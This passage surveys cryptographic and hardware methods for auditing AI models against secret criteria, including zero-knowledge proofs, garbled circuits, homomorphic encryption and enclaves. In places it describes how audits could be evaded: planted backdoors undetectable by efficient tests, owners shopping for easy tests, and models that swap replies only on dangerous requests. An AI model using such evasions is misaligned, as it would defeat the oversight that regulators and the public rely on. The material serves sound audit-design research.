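Some limits apply to every method of testing a model, with or without a proof. An often-cited one is Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose a procedure could tell whether a program ever prints a password. If we add a final step that prints a password to a program that otherwise prints nothing, the new program prints one exactly if the original finishes. The procedure would therefore reveal whether any given program of this kind finishes, which Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do.

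Rice's theorem doesn't prevent an auditor from checking a neural network with fixed weights and a maximum input length. Such a network always finishes after a known number of steps, and it has a finite number of possible inputs, so an auditor could in principle try them all. In practice there are far too many, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹⁸ texts of 100 tokens. The theorem is relevant to an AI agent that can run programs and store unlimited notes, because such a system could carry out any computation. But it rules out only a procedure that works for every agent, so a proof about a particular agent may still be possible.

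The practical obstacle is that exact methods are slow. A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and when the input region allows both, an exact method may have to examine each possibility separately. Thirty such neurons can produce up to about a billion combinations. The largest networks in PANDA's tests have 3,072 hidden neurons. Zhong and colleagues also ran FairProof, an earlier system that enumerates these combinations, on a digit network with only 20 hidden neurons. Four of five runs exceeded the one-hour limit, and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 GB.

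Exact verification of robustness is NP-hard, so no known method avoids such growth in every case. CROWN is fast because it only computes bounds. If the bounds are tight enough, they prove that the network is robust, but if they are too loose, the network may or may not be robust. An auditor therefore can't treat a missing PANDA proof as evidence that a network is fragile.

Proving that a network is *not* robust is much easier. One altered input that changes the answer is enough to prove it, and the owner can prove that input's effect with two runs of the model. If every robust network had a short certificate of robustness that a computer could check efficiently, then NP and co-NP, two classes of problems that most theorists believe to be different, would be the same. So some robust networks probably have no short proof of robustness, however much computing power the owner has.

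In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model's trainer can plant defects that no efficient test can find. An auditor's criterion is an efficient test, so a proof that the model passed it can't rule out such a defect.

A proof about how the model was built may still help. Dahlem and Vieira point out that this limit concerns telling a defective model from a clean one without a reference, and that it doesn't prevent a publisher from proving a structural relation to a declared monitor. With ZkAudit, the owner instead proves that an agreed training procedure produced the weights, and takes the order of the training examples from a public source of randomness. But an owner can follow that procedure on manipulated data, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that ZkAudit doesn't protect against this.

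## Can a proof keep the checked property secret from the public?

A proof can keep the checked property secret from the public as long as one party knows both the model and the criterion. Suppose a regulator gives an owner 100 dangerous requests in confidence, and the owner wants to show its customers that the model refuses at least 95 of them. Or suppose the law gives the regulator a copy of the weights, and the regulator wants to show the public that it ran the test it had prepared. In both cases the prover can compute the whole witness, and the verifiers are outsiders who see neither the test nor the weights. Cryptographers know how to build such proofs, but it is harder to give outsiders a reason to care about the result of a test they can't read.

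### Turning the criterion into data

Often only the numbers in a criterion need to be secret. The public can know that the audit runs some requests, counts the refusals by a fixed rule and compares the count with a threshold. The requests and the threshold move from the public input into the witness, and the equations stay the same. A probe's weights can move in the same way. The probe's score is then a sum of products of two secret numbers, which the proof already has to handle in every layer of a model with secret weights.

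If the form of the criterion must also stay secret, the prover can use a universal circuit. A circuit is a fixed network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. A universal circuit takes a program and some data as inputs and runs the program on the data. *Valiant's Universal Circuit is Practical* (Kiss and Schneider, 2016) defines it as a circuit UC such that, for every function f up to a given size, there is a string of program bits p with UC(p, x) = f(x). The same public circuit works for every criterion up to that size, and the prover keeps p secret by putting it in the witness.

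A single programmable gate illustrates the idea. It has two input bits, a and b, and four program bits, one for each combination of inputs. Its output is

p₀₀(1 − a)(1 − b) + p₀₁(1 − a)b + p₁₀a(1 − b) + p₁₁ab.

With the program bits 0, 0, 0, 1, this equals ab, so the gate computes "a and b". With 0, 1, 1, 1, it computes "a or b". The verifier checks the same equation in both cases and can't tell which gate the prover chose.

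Hiding the wiring takes more gates. Each gate in a secret program of n gates can take input from any earlier gate, so specifying its two sources takes about 2 log₂ n bits. The universal circuit has to read all these bits, so its size must grow at least in proportion to n log n. In 1976 Leslie Valiant came within a constant factor of this limit, with constructions of about 5n log₂ n and 4.75n log₂ n gates. For a criterion with a million gates, log₂ n is about 20, so the circuit that hides its form is nearly 100 times larger than the criterion itself.

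This is practical for an audit if the universal circuit contains only the program that judges the replies. The model's architecture is usually public, so the prover can prove the model's run layer by layer as usual and feed the replies into the universal circuit. Putting the model's run there too would multiply its size by more than 200 and destroy the regular matrix structure that makes sum-check fast.

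Some facts about the criterion still leak. The size of the universal circuit sets an upper limit on the size of the secret program, and the length of the model's run sets one on the number and length of the requests. The prover can obscure these facts by padding. For example, it can hide whether a test has 40 requests or 100 by always running 100 and giving each one a secret bit that determines whether the reply counts. Each padding request takes as much computation to prove as a real one.

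### Committing to a private function

A prover that applies the same secret function many times can commit to it once. Boneh, Nguyen and Ozdemir (2021), in *Efficient Functional Commitments*, designed such commitments for all arithmetic circuits of bounded size. Among the uses they suggest are bail decisions and credit scores, where the operator of a secret process should be able to show that it treats everyone alike. For a lender with a secret scoring function f, the procedure is as follows:

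1. The lender publishes a commitment c to f, with a proof that c is well formed and that f really is a function.
2. A customer submits financial data x.
3. The lender returns the score y, with a proof that the function behind c gives y on input x.

The customer sees c, x, y and the two proofs, but learns nothing else about f apart from the bound on its size.

Daza, Montes and Ràfols explain the construction in *Improving the Efficiency of Function-Hiding Functional Commitments*. Many proof systems have a preprocessing step that condenses the equations of a computation into a short verification key. The verifier reads only this key, so the key can also serve as a commitment to the function. But ordinary proof systems assume that someone honest does the preprocessing, whereas here the prover does it in private and could publish a malformed key. Ordinary zero knowledge is also too weak, because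 it hides the witness but not the equations. The scheme needs a stronger property called index privacy, which requires that a simulator can produce convincing transcripts without knowing the function.

The remaining obstacle is that a set of equations may not define a function. Suppose the lender's secret rule for computing a score y from a customer's data x is y × y = x, modulo 97. For x = 4, both 2 and 95 satisfy the rule, so the lender could give one customer a score of 2 and another a score of 95 on identical data, each with a valid proof.

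Boneh and colleagues rule this out with a *proof of function relation*. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Lavin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard form of their equations as (A·w) ∘ (B·w) = C·w. Here A, B and C are matrices, w is a list of every input, intermediate value and output, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If each row of A and B uses only earlier entries of w, and the same row of C picks out only the next entry, then the inputs determine every later value. The rule y × y = x breaks this pattern because y, the value to be computed, is on the left. The prover shows that its secret matrices follow the pattern without revealing them.

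The first version needed proofs of about 21 kB. Daza and colleagues reduced this to about 1.6 kB by adding random numbers when they encode the function. The usual encoding has no randomness, so every value of the encoded function that the verifier sees reveals some information about the function. With the random numbers, the prover can safely reveal a limited number of these values, which allows a more efficient kind of commitment.

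In these functional commitment schemes, the function's input is public. When an auditor applies a criterion to a model, the input is the model, so a functional commitment alone would expose the weights. To keep both the criterion and the weights secret, the prover must commit to each separately and prove that the committed criterion returns "pass" on the committed weights.

### Hiding which program ran

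*Zexe* (Bowe, Chiesa and colleagues, 2021) hides both the data and the program behind a transaction on a public ledger, the kind of shared record that cryptocurrencies use. Earlier private ledgers hid a transaction's inputs and outputs but revealed which program governed it. If thousands of currencies shared such a ledger, an observer would still learn which currency changed hands.

Zexe stores data in records. Each record contains some content, its owner's address and two programs, a birth predicate that must return "true" when someone creates the record and a death predicate that must return "true" when someone uses it up. Only a single commitment to all of this appears on the ledger.

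To make a transaction, a user proves that the old records are somewhere on the ledger, that the user holds those records' secret keys, and that the death predicates of the old records and the birth predicates of the new ones all return "true". Everyone else sees the proof, an optional public note, a commitment to each new record, and a serial number for each old record, which prevents anyone from using that record twice. They learn roughly how many records the transaction involved, but not which programs ran. A transaction with two old and two new records is 968 bytes, and anyone can verify it in tens of milliseconds. Creating it takes under a minute, plus the time to prove the programs.

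Bowe and colleagues use two layers of proof to avoid the overhead of a universal computation. For each predicate, the user makes an inner proof with equations tailored to that predicate. The outer proof shows that the user has inner proofs that are valid under the verification keys in the committed records. An inner proof doesn't need to hide its predicate, because only the outer proof is published. Checking an inner proof is the same short computation for every predicate, so the outer equations don't depend on which predicates the user ran.

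The same design would work for a hidden audit criterion, provided the inner proof is quick to verify. FlashProve's proofs would be a poor fit because they are slow to verify, and the outer proof would have to cover the entire verification computation.

Zexe's inner proofs also need public parameters for each program, and whoever generates them could keep a secret that lets them forge proofs. A Zexe user can choose which applications to trust, but outsiders can't inspect the parameters for a criterion they aren't allowed to see. *VeriZexe*, a later design by Xiong, Chen and colleagues, uses a universal setup, in which one set of parameters works for every program.

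Hiding the programs makes counterfeiting possible. Someone who receives a record worth one coin can't see which program created it, and a dishonest user could have written a program that makes coins from nothing. Bowe and colleagues first consider labelling each record, inside its commitment, with the program that created it, and allowing only records with the same label in a transaction. This stops counterfeiting but also prevents exchanges between currencies. In the final design, each predicate can read the whole transaction, including the identities of the other predicates, and reject the transaction if it includes a program that the predicate doesn't allow.

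### The triviality problem

A hidden audit criterion has the same weakness. "This model passes a hidden test" is true of every model, because the test could be a program that always returns "pass". Making the prover commit to the criterion in advance doesn't help, because it could commit to that program.

The commitment therefore has to come from someone outsiders trust, such as a regulator. The proof then shows that the model passed the criterion that this trusted party committed to.

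A regulator that approves many criteria can sign each of them instead. The prover shows that the model passes a criterion with a valid signature. Outsiders check the proof against the regulator's public key without learning which criterion was used. The signed text should include an expiry date and the kind of model the criterion applies to. Otherwise an owner could certify a language model with a criterion that the regulator had approved for spam filters, or had since withdrawn.

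Outsiders can also test the hidden criterion. Once the prover has committed to it, they can name some open models, whose weights are already public, and demand the criterion's verdict on each. A functional commitment provides this, with the open model as x and the verdict as y. If models known to give dangerous help fail and careful ones pass, the criterion isn't empty. It could still be lenient on dangers that none of those models exhibits, and every verdict reveals a little about the criterion.

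### Eight approved tests

A regulator can also publish a list of approved tests, or just a short value that commits it to the list. Suppose it has eight tests, numbered 0 to 7. It hashes each test together with random digits to get h₀ to h₇. It then hashes neighbouring pairs to get h₀₁, h₂₃, h₄₅ and h₆₇, hashes those in pairs to get h₀₁₂₃ and h₄₅₆₇, and hashes these two together to get the root. The regulator publishes only the root and gives the tests to the owner in confidence.

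Suppose the owner's model passes test 5. The witness contains the weights, the test with its random digits, and the three hashes that connect the test to the root: h₄, h₆₇ and h₀₁₂₃. The proof shows that the following computation gives the published root:

1. Hash the test to get h₅.
2. Hash h₄ and h₅ together to get h₄₅.
3. Hash h₄₅ and h₆₇ together to get h₄₅₆₇.
4. Hash h₀₁₂₃ and h₄₅₆₇ together to get the root.

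The order within each pair would reveal the position, so the prover hides it with a secret bit b at each level. If u is the hash computed so far and v is the one supplied from the path, the left and right inputs to the next hash are

(1 − b)u + bv and bu + (1 − b)v.

When b is 0, u goes on the left, and when b is 1, it goes on the right. For test 5 the three bits are 1, 0 and 1, which is 5 in binary. The proof also shows that each bit is 0 or 1, and that the committed model passes the test at the start of the path. Outsiders see the root, the commitment to the weights, the verdict and the proof. They learn that the model passed one of the eight tests, but not which. With a million tests, the path would need only 20 hashes. Zexe uses the same kind of hidden path to show that a record is on the ledger.

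All eight tests must look the same to outsiders, so the prover has to pad them to the same length. Otherwise, a longer run would reveal which test was used.

The owner can still choose the easiest test. If its model passes test 5 and fails the other seven, the owner can always produce a valid proof. A regulator acting as prover has the same freedom, and could pick an easy test for a company it favours and a hard one for its rival. The prover therefore shouldn't choose the test, but if outsiders chose it, they would know which one it was. A joint random draw solves both problems:

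1. The owner commits to the weights.
2. The prover picks a secret random number r from 0 to 7 and publishes a commitment to it.
3. Outsiders then publish a random number s from 0 to 7.
4. The prover adds r and s, subtracts 8 if the sum is 8 or more, and runs the test with that number.

If r is 3 and s is 2, the prover must run test 5. The proof now also shows that the path's three secret bits encode the correct test number for the committed r and the published s. The prover can't control which test is drawn, because it committed to r before seeing s. Outsiders know s but not r, so to them every test is equally likely. The model that passes only one test now has a one-in-eight chance of being certified.

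This repair fails if the prover can repeat the draw in private. With ten draws, the same model would have about a 74% chance (1 − (7/8)¹⁰) of getting its one easy test. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law-review article about automated decisions, calls this "shopping" for a favourable result. It points out that a decision-maker can do this even when the random numbers are fixed, by changing the order of the cases. The public therefore needs a record of every draw, with the draws made in a fixed order, and should count a missing proof as a failure.

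The outsiders' number must also come from someone who isn't helping the prover, since an accomplice who knew r could choose s to match. Kroll and colleagues discuss public sources, such as the random numbers that the US standards agency NIST publishes every few minutes. Some people distrust that source because NIST once standardised a random number generator with a suspected intelligence-agency backdoor. Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing several sources. If each contributor commits to a number before seeing the others, the total is random as long as one of them is honest.

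A random draw doesn't make the tests any harder. An owner who has all eight tests in advance can train the model to pass every one, and the public can't tell from the proof whether the owner did this.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Kroll and colleagues were mainly concerned with governments and companies that use computers to make decisions about people, such as whose tax returns to audit. They replied to the many legal scholars who had called for such systems to be transparent that some rules stop working once people know them. If a tax agency published the signs it looks for in a return, cheats would remove those signs and the agency would have to find others. Some rules are also trade secrets, and the data they use is often private.

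One proposal is for the decision-maker to keep the rule secret but prove that it followed the rule. The decision-maker publishes a commitment A to the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect. For each case, it then publishes a commitment B to the person's data and a commitment C to the decision, with a zero-knowledge proof that rule A gives decision C on data B. The public sees three short values and a proof. Since every case refers to the same A, each person can check that the decision-maker used the same rule for everyone. If someone challenges a decision, a court can order the decision-maker to open the commitments and compare the contents with the published values.

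The scheme applies directly to a regulator that has the weights of several companies' models. A would be the hidden criterion, B the weights of one model and C the verdict on that model. Each company could confirm, without seeing the criterion or its rivals' weights, that the regulator applied the same criterion to every model.

Kroll and colleagues call this property *procedural regularity*, and they stress that it doesn't make a rule good policy. Likewise, they say software verification can show that a program matches its specification but not that the specification is lawful. A rule applied consistently can still single people out. In their example, a tax agency that gives extra weight to one combination of postcode, sex and month of birth may be targeting a handful of individuals, although it runs the same program on every return. Committing to the rule early helps only if the decision-maker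 doesn't yet know who will be subject to it, and a regulator usually knows which few companies it will audit.

A hidden audit criterion could contain an exception of the same kind, such as "return 'pass' if the weights match this commitment". The regulator would apply the criterion to every company, but only one would benefit from the exception. Kroll and colleagues suggest also proving properties of the rule, for example that it uses certain inputs only for certain purposes, or that a credit score would have been the same for an applicant of the other sex. A regulator could similarly prove that its criterion reads only the model's replies and never the commitment to its weights. The criterion could still contain a subtler exception, because the reply to a single well-chosen request can be enough to identify a company's model. To rule that out, someone the outsiders trust has to read the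 criterion before the regulator commits to it.

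## Can the property be kept secret from the model's owner?

An ordinary zero-knowledge proof can't keep the criterion from the model's owner. The prover needs the whole witness, and only the owner has the weights, so the owner has to be the prover. Even if the auditor's 100 dangerous requests are part of the witness, the owner's software has to read them to run the model on them.

An auditor can keep its scoring rule secret by testing the model through the interface customers use and scoring the replies on its own machines. *CLEVA* (2023), a platform for evaluating Chinese language models, works this way. But the owner still receives every request in plain text. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a proposal for confidential safety tests, warns that even a contract or a no-logging service may not keep private test questions out of later training data.

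*TRUCE* (2024) sorts the options for private tests by whether the parties trust the model's owner, the test's owner or a third party. A test run through the model's interface requires trusting the model's owner, who sees the requests. The parties can only hide the requests from the owner by trusting the auditor with the weights, trusting hardware with both the weights and the requests, or doing far more computation.

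### Giving the auditor the weights

If a law or contract gives the auditor a copy of the weights, the auditor can be the prover:

1. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. The auditor publishes a commitment to the criterion.
3. The owner hands over the weights in confidence, and the auditor checks that they match the commitment.
4. The auditor runs the criterion and publishes the verdict, with a proof that the committed criterion gives this verdict on the committed weights.

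The auditor commits to the criterion before it receives the weights, so it can't tailor the criterion to this model's flaws. The owner is now one of the verifiers, so it can check that the auditor reported the verdict correctly without seeing the requests.

This arrangement needs little more computation than an ordinary proof. However, FlashProve produces proofs for a customer who knows the request, so the system would need an extension that moves requests into the witness.

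The difficulty is getting the owner to agree. *CLEVA* reports that an earlier benchmark, which kept its test set private and required developers to submit their weights, was unpopular because many developers considered their weights highly confidential. The auditor would have to protect the weights as well as the owner does, and a theft could not be undone. The auditor could instead work on the owner's premises, but would then run its secret criterion on the owner's machines.

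### Garbled circuits

Secure two-party computation lets both sides keep their secrets. The classic method is Yao's garbled circuit, in which one party encrypts a circuit and the other runs it but cannot read the values inside. *MAGE* (2021), a memory system for such computations, calls the two parties the garbler and the evaluator.

Suppose the auditor is the garbler and has a secret bit a, the owner is the evaluator and has a secret bit b, and the circuit is a single gate that computes "a and b":

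1. The auditor picks six random strings, called labels: A₀ and A₁ for the two values of a, B₀ and B₁ for those of b, and C₀ and C₁ for those of the output.
2. It encrypts C₁ with the keys A₁ and B₁ together. It encrypts C₀ three times, once with each of the other pairs. Then it shuffles the four ciphertexts and sends them to the owner.
3. It sends the label for its own bit, for example A₁. The owner sees a random string and can't tell whether it stands for 0 or 1.
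4. The owner gets the label for b by oblivious transfer, a protocol that gives the owner whichever of the two labels it chooses without showing the auditor which one it chose.
5. The owner can decrypt exactly one of the four ciphertexts, and obtains C₀ or C₁.

In a larger circuit, the output label becomes a key for the next gate. The owner evaluates the whole circuit this way, and the auditor reveals only what the final labels mean.

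*MAGE* warns that reusing a garbled circuit with different inputs is insecure. If the owner ran the single gate with both B₀ and B₁, it could decrypt two ciphertexts and compare the output labels, which would differ if a is 1 and match if a is 0. The auditor therefore has to garble a new circuit for every audit.

### A check that exposes the criterion

Jawurek, Kerschbaum and Orlandi turned this method into a zero-knowledge proof in *Zero-Knowledge Using Garbled Circuits* (2013). Heath and Kolesnikov explain how it works in *Stacked Garbling for Disjunctive Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. Both parties agree on a circuit that outputs 1 if the witness satisfies the statement, and the verifier garbles it. The prover evaluates the garbled circuit on the witness and obtains the label for 1. That label is a random string the prover couldn't have guessed, so having it is evidence that the statement is true.

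A dishonest verifier could garble some other circuit, such as one that outputs the first bit of the witness. To prevent this, the protocol adds four steps:

1. The prover commits to the output label instead of sending it.
2. The verifier reveals the random seed from which it generated the garbled circuit.
3. The prover generates the circuit again from the seed and compares it with the one it received.
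4. If the two match, the prover opens its commitment.

Revealing the seed protects the weights and doesn't harm an ordinary verifier, which has no secret input. But it would expose an auditor's secret criterion to the owner. The seed determines both labels of every wire, so the owner could look up whether each label it received for the criterion stood for 0 or 1.

The protocol would still keep the criterion secret until the owner had committed to its result. That is enough for a test the auditor plans to use only once, because the owner can't change that result afterwards. It isn't enough if the auditor wants to reuse the requests, or if the requests are themselves dangerous.

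Some faster versions wouldn't provide even this temporary secrecy. Frederiksen, Nielsen and Orlandi, in *Privacy-Free Garbled Circuits with Applications To Efficient Zero-Knowledge*, note that the prover in such a protocol knows every input bit and therefore every intermediate value. Their garbling is more efficient because it doesn't hide these values from the evaluator.

An older safeguard, called cut-and-choose, protects both secrets. The auditor garbles several copies of a public universal circuit, which takes the criterion as input data. The owner picks some copies at random, and the auditor reveals their seeds so the owner can check that they were garbled honestly. The auditor sends the labels for its criterion only for the remaining copies, so the checked ones reveal nothing about the criterion. If there are two copies and the auditor has tampered with one, the owner catches it half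 the time. Using more copies makes tampering more likely to be caught but takes more work.

### Private function evaluation

When one party has a secret input and the other a secret function, cryptographers call the task private function evaluation. A universal circuit reduces it to ordinary two-party computation, but greatly enlarges the function's circuit. In 2011, Katz and Malka, in *Constant-Round Private Function Evaluation with Linear Complexity*, found a method whose work grows only in proportion to the number of gates. With the owner's weights as the input and the auditor's criterion as the function, it works like this:

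1. The owner picks two random labels for each input bit and for the output of each gate. It encrypts them with its own public key and sends them to the auditor.
2. The auditor, who knows how the gates connect, copies the encrypted labels to the gate inputs they should feed. It disguises each pair by turning every label s into αs + β, with fresh random numbers α and β. The encryption allows this arithmetic without decrypting the labels.
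3. The owner decrypts the disguised labels, which look random and don't reveal which wires they came from. It garbles each gate separately and sends the results, along with the labels for its own input.
4. The auditor evaluates the circuit. Between gates, it applies the same α and β to turn one gate's output label into the next gate's input label.

Every gate is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. Any circuit can be built from NAND gates, so the gate type reveals nothing about the circuit. The owner learns the number of gates and the lengths of the input and output, but not what the circuit computes. With a small change, the protocol can give the result to the owner instead of the auditor.

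This basic version assumes that both parties follow the protocol. Katz and Malka also sketch protection against a dishonest input provider, here the owner. *Making Private Function Evaluation Safer, Faster, and Simpler*, by Liu, Wang and Yiu, later added protection against a dishonest function provider, here the auditor. In their protocol, the auditor adds a zero-knowledge proof that its disguised labels come from connecting the gates in some valid way. The auditor can also prepare a criterion once and run it with any number of owners, which suits a regulator that audits several companies.

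Liu and colleagues offer a version that needs less computation, in which cheating succeeds with some probability but is likely to harm the cheater. With a 50% chance of detection, it takes about 2.6 times as much computation as a protocol that assumes the parties are honest. An honest party that detects cheating gets a certificate proving it, which it can show to outsiders without revealing its own secret input. The prospect of public proof that it cheated may be enough to deter a regulator or a large company.

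### Two-party computation on language models

Gate-by-gate methods are far too slow for a language model. Heath and Kolesnikov report that a laptop can process 20 million AND gates a second, but that a one-gigabit-per-second network can transmit only about 6 million. Those figures are for the light garbling used in zero-knowledge proofs. Garbling that also hides the criterion typically needs twice as much data, which halves the network rate to about 3 million gates a second.

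If multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes roughly 100 such gates, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 800 billion gates per token. Transmitting the gates for one token would take about three days. An audit with 100 texts of 1,024 tokens each would take more than 800 years.

Faster systems split each number into two random shares instead of encrypting each bit. For example, 37 can be split into 80 and 54, which add up to 37 modulo 97. Neither share alone reveals anything about the number. Two machines can add shared numbers without communicating. To multiply them, the machines use random data prepared in advance.

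*FuseFSS* (2026) handles functions such as softmax by splitting the function itself into two keys, one for each machine. With one GPU in each machine, it took about 3 seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-large, an older model with about 340 million parameters. This was a quarter less time than an earlier system, Sigma, took. Sigma has also run Llama-2-7B, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*.

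*FuseFSS* guarantees security only if both sides follow the protocol, which is a weak basis for an audit between parties who distrust each other. Even with a protocol that is secure against cheating, the owner could supply different weights, so the computation also has to check them against the owner's commitment. Hashing an 8-billion-parameter model inside a garbled circuit would take trillions of gates. A commitment designed for efficient proofs would reduce this work, but nobody has shown the complete combination for a large language model.

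### Computing on an encrypted criterion

Fully homomorphic encryption lets the owner run the model on requests the owner can't read. The auditor encrypts the requests and keeps the key. The owner computes on the ciphertexts and returns an encrypted result, which only the auditor can decrypt.

A textbook scheme with unrealistically small numbers shows how this is possible. The secret key is 97. To encrypt a bit, the auditor adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 97 to it. One encryption of 1 is 1 + 6 + 5 × 97 = 492, and another is 1 + 4 + 8 × 97 = 781. To decrypt, the auditor divides by 97 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even.

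The owner doesn't know the key but can still multiply the two ciphertexts to get 384,252. Dividing that by the key leaves a remainder of 7 × 5 = 35, which is odd, so the product decrypts to 1, which is 1 × 1. Adding the ciphertexts gives a remainder of 12, which is even, so the sum decrypts to 0, which is 1 + 1 modulo 2. These two operations are enough to build any circuit.

The small random numbers, called noise, grow with each multiplication. If the owner multiplies the product by 781 again, the noise reaches 35 × 5 = 175. Dividing 175 by 97 leaves a remainder of 78, so the auditor reads 0 instead of 1. Practical schemes avoid such errors with bootstrapping, a computationally intensive operation that reduces the noise in a ciphertext without decrypting it. *Cerium* (2025), a system that spreads encrypted computation over several GPUs, needs 5,890 bootstraps to process one prompt with Llama-3-8B.

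Researchers have made this much faster within a year. All the following times are for one pass of Llama-3-8B over about 128 tokens:

| System | Date | One GPU | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cerium* | December 2025 | 241 s (B200) | 43 s |
| Themis | September 2026 | 366.4 s (H100) | – |
| TurboFHE | November 2026 | 94.5 s (H100) | 25.3 s |

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) present Themis in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* and have made their software public. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that decides how to divide the computation among the available GPUs. *Cerium* reports that the same prompt takes 0.02 seconds without encryption, so its encrypted version is about 12,000 times slower on one GPU.

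At TurboFHE's speed, one H100 could process 100 short requests in about 2.6 hours. But a single pass produces only the first token of each reply, and each further token needs more encrypted computation. A criterion that uses a probe would fit this method better, because the probe can use the activations from a single pass. The auditor would encrypt the probe's weights along with the requests.

These systems protect the customer's prompt, but an audit also has to protect the weights, which Fan and colleagues treat as public. If the weights were secret, the owner would have to disguise the result before returning it, because its noise can reveal information about the computation. In the small example, the auditor sees the remainder itself, 35, and not just that it is odd.

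Fan and colleagues also assume that the server runs the prescribed model, so an auditor would want a proof that the owner used the committed weights. Wang built such proofs for inputs that the owner can read. For encrypted inputs, the proof would have to cover the homomorphic operations, which require much more computation than the model's own arithmetic. If proving multiplied the time by 72, as it does in FlashProve for ordinary inference, 100 requests would take about eight days on one H100 at TurboFHE's speed. The real factor is unknown because none of these systems includes a proof for encrypted inputs.

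*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms* proposes a check that uses the encryption and needs less computation. The user hides three check tokens at random positions in the prompt and arranges the attention step so that they don't affect the other tokens. The user already knows what scores the correct model gives these tokens. A provider that can't read the prompt doesn't know which tokens to process correctly, so substituting another model almost certainly changes the scores. In tests, processing the same tokens in batches of different sizes changed the scores by a total of at most about 11, while one extra training step changed them by at least 471.

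For one pass of Llama-2-7B, a second protocol from the same paper, "logit fingerprinting with noise", was about 15 times faster with Sigma than the best zero-knowledge proof at the time. FlashProve and *Sable* have since made proofs much faster, so the protocol may no longer be faster.

The check with hidden tokens has two weaknesses for an audit. First, it assumes the weights are public, because someone trustworthy has to calculate the correct scores in advance. Second, a dishonest owner could add an encrypted step that replaces the reply only when the request looks dangerous, and the three check tokens would still get the correct scores. The owner's program can react to the request even though encryption prevents the owner from reading it.

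### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and signs a statement of which code ran. Both parties can send their secrets to it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured Llama-2-7B in enclaves on CPUs and GPUs, and concluded that enclaves are currently the only practical way to protect language-model inference.

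Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete audit around enclaves. The auditor first agrees on the test code and data with a regulator. The audit then runs as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a public software image and generates a new pair of encryption keys.
2. The processor signs a statement that contains a measurement of the image and the enclave's public key. The owner and the auditor check the signature and compare the measurement with that of the software they expect.
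3. The owner encrypts the weights for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test code and data.
4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps either side's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
5. The test code outputs a single overall score. The processor signs a statement that links this score to hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

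An owner who guesses which collection of requests the auditor used could confirm the guess by hashing that collection and comparing the result with the hash in the last step. The auditor can prevent this by adding random digits to the data before hashing it, as in a commitment.

The same design connects the audit to the deployed model. Customers send their prompts to an enclave that accepts only a model whose hash matches the audited model's, and each reply comes with a signed statement naming the model and its score. If the audited model is a compressed version of another, a separate enclave can do the compression and sign a statement linking the two models' hashes. This proves where the compressed model came from but doesn't guarantee that the original behaves the same way.

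Schnabl and colleagues tested the design on an Amazon cloud processor, using Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, while the 16-bit model on a GPU without an enclave produced 202. Accuracy on MMLU was 51.4%, against 58.9% for the 16-bit model. The paper reports that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but the prices it lists, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, give a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the same kind of processor without an enclave.

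Even so, an audit of this kind is affordable. Generating the 100 replies would take about an hour and a half and cost about 60 cents if each had 100 tokens. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with enclave support could reduce the overhead to about five times ordinary inference. At the time, though, such enclaves couldn't span several GPUs, which limited the size of the model.

*Double Blind Evals* uses a similar enclave. The auditor has to write test code for a model it can't access, so the owner publishes a mock interface that accepts the same commands as the real model, and the auditor develops its test against that. The weights and the prompts then travel to the enclave through separate encrypted connections.

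Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to read or alter data inside enclaves, so enclaves offer weaker protection than a mathematical proof. Running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers would make the result harder to forge. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the secrets less safe, because a single broken enclave is enough to leak them.

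### The four arrangements compared

The last column lists the largest models in the results described here. Except for the enclave, these results come from related tasks rather than a complete audit with a secret criterion.

| Arrangement | Who learns the weights | Who learns the criterion | What the parties must trust | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor receives the weights | Owner and auditor | Auditor | The auditor's discretion and computer security | 400 billion parameters, with requests known to the verifier (FlashProve) |
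| Secure two-party computation | Owner | Auditor | The cryptography and, in the fast systems, that both sides follow the protocol | 7 billion (Sigma) |
| The owner computes on an encrypted criterion | Owner, if the result is properly disguised | Auditor | The cryptography and, without a further proof, that the owner uses the committed weights | 8 billion, one pass over a short text (TurboFHE) |
| Trusted execution environment | Owner | Auditor and, in *Attestable Audits*, a regulator | The hardware's manufacturer and the public software image | 8 billion, with 4-bit weights (*Attestable Audits*) |

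For an audit today, the realistic choices are to give the auditor the weights or to use an enclave. The two cryptographic methods remove the need to trust an auditor or manufacturer with the secrets, but they are still too slow for long replies from large models.

### What a malicious criterion could extract

An owner who can't see the criterion has to worry about what it computes. Katz and Malka note that private function evaluation is meaningless if the function can be anything, because whoever chooses it could pick one that returns its input unchanged. An auditor could use such a function to obtain all the model's weights. The parties therefore have to agree on some limits on the function, starting with the length of its output.

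A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit. A model with 400 billion 4-bit weights contains 1.6 trillion bits, so copying it through such verdicts would take 1.6 trillion audits, or about 50,000 years at one audit a second.

But one bit can reveal sensitive information. Suppose an auditor suspects that a company trained its model on a certain unpublished manuscript. The auditor could write a secret criterion that measures how well the model predicts the manuscript's text and returns "fail" if the predictions are suspiciously good. The auditor would then learn something about the training data, while the owner would believe that its model had failed a safety test.

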